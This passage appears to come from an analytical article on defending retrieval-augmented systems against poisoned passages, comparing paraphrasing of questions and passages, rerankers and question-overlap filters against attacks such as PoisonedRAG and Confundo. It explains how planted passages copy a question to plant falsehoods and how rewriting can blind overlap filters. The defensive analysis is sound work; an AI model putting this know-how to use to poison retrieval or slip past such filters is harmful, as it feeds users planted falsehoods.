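A simple calculation shows why the missing number matters. Let a be the share of questions under attack, s the share of attacked questions that rewriting saves, and c the share of ordinary questions it spoils, after subtracting those it improves. Let w be the number of spoiled answers that would do as much harm as one planted falsehood. Leaving delay aside, rewriting does more good than harm when

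a × s × w > (1 − a) × c

In the original PoisonedRAG test, paraphrasing lowered attack success by at most 12 percentage points. Suppose that rewriting achieves this reduction but spoils the answers to 1 percent of ordinary questions. If a planted falsehood is no worse than any other bad answer, rewriting does more good than harm only when attackers target more than 7.7 percent of all questions. If it is ten times worse, the threshold falls to 0.8 percent. With the same tenfold harm, an attacker who prepares for paraphrasing and limits the reduction to 2 points would raise the threshold to 4.8 percent.

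On most systems, attackers are unlikely to target as much as several percent of questions, though a medical or financial service might set w far above ten. The effect of rewriting on clean questions matters a lot because if rewriting improves ordinary answers, c is negative and the condition always holds.

### Paraphrasing the question, the passages or both

For a system that already has other defenses, what matters is how much protection rewriting adds, which may be less than it provides alone. *Confundo* provides one of the few measurements. In the Harry Potter test described earlier, which used Llama-3-8B to answer, it tested paraphrasing the question, the retrieved passages, or both.

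| What the system paraphrased | Confundo's attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% |
| The question | 81% |
| The retrieved passages | 76% |
| Both | 73% |

Paraphrasing the question lowered the attack success rate by 7 percentage points when it was the only defense, but by only 3 points when the system also paraphrased the passages. If the two defenses had worked independently, using both would have lowered the rate to about 70 percent. They seem to stop some of the same attacks, although a difference of three points could also be due to chance.

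With Qwen3-8B as the answering model, paraphrasing lowered the success rate only from 88 to 83 percent. The paper does not attribute this figure to a particular form of paraphrasing. The attacker trained Confundo on a smaller model from the same family, which may explain why paraphrasing was less effective against its texts on Qwen3-8B.

The comparison also included PoisonedRAG and three other attacks. Confundo had the highest success rate under every form of paraphrasing and with both answering models. When both questions and passages were paraphrased, it still succeeded 73 percent of the time, while the next best attack, AuthChain, reached 54 percent with no defense. These figures come from Confundo's own designers. The attack was trained on paraphrased questions but, as far as its design shows, not on paraphrased passages, which could be one reason why paraphrasing the passages worked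 better as a defense.

Paraphrasing the retrieved passages also takes more computation than paraphrasing the question. With three passages of up to 128 tokens each, a paraphraser might have to write nearly 400 tokens before the answering model could start, compared with perhaps 15 for a question. Every clean passage goes through the paraphraser too, which could drop a date or change a figure. Paraphrasing the passages doesn't consistently work better, either, since the two methods did about equally well against MIRAGE.

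A reranker lowered Confundo's success rate to 78 percent, a slightly larger drop than paraphrasing the question produced. Many systems already use a reranker to improve search. The Confundo paper did not test the two defenses together, so it doesn't show whether rewriting would still help in a system that has a reranker.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* argues for another approach, which is to act on documents and their embeddings. Examples include averaging the embeddings of a document's fragments and masking the tokens that most raise its similarity to the question. However, with Contriever on NQ, these methods cut the share of searches that found a relevant document from 78 percent to between 54 and 69 percent.

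### Filters that look for the user's question

Rewriting can also weaken a defense that works well without it. Some filters, including one in TRIS, discard retrieved passages that overlap too closely with the user's question. If a paraphraser runs first, the filter may receive only the reworded question and miss passages in which the attacker copied the original wording.

In the OpenAI example, a black-box PoisonedRAG passage opens with "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and so contains all six words of the original question. The paraphrase, "Who holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI?", has ten words, and the copied question contains only four of them: "who", "the", "of" and "OpenAI". A filter that discards passages containing at least 80 percent of the question's words would catch the passage when given the original question but miss it when given the paraphrase, unless the false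 text after the copied question supplied enough of the missing words.

No published experiment appears to combine such a filter with query rewriting. The TRIS experiments tested the reverse case, in which the attacker rewords the copy of the question inside the passage, and the attack's success rate on NQ rose by 29 points. A similar rise seems likely when the system rewords the question and the attacker leaves the copy unchanged. Rewriting could then do more harm than good, since paraphrasing alone has rarely lowered the success rate of such attacks by more than 15 points.

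The remedy is to keep the user's original question, q, and compare each passage p with both q and the rewritten question q':

discard p if the larger of overlap(q, p) and overlap(q', p) exceeds the threshold

Comparing passages with the original question catches those that copy it. Comparing them with the rewritten question can catch an attacker who expected paraphrasing and opened the passage with a similar rewording. The rewritten question also matters in chat systems, where a user might type "who runs it now?" after several messages about OpenAI. Before searching, the system may turn this into "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", which could be the question the attacker copied. A filter that checked passages only against the user's message would miss the copy.

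Comparing passages with each extra wording of the query can also remove more clean passages. Help pages and forum threads often use a common question as their heading, and those pages may hold the best answer. If comparing with one wording removes 1 percent of clean passages, comparing with five could remove up to 5 percent. The filter should also run before the final selection, for instance on the top 20 passages, so that other passages can replace any it discards.

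Rewriting adds less to a system with a working filter, because the filter already removes passages that copy the question, which are the ones rewriting was meant to disrupt. Attacks that don't copy the question, such as CamoDocs, pass the filter, but rewriting had no measurable effect on them either. With some retrievers, rewriting might still help, mainly against passages that rely on a token string fitted to a single wording of the question. The filter can miss these passages because they may share no words with the question.
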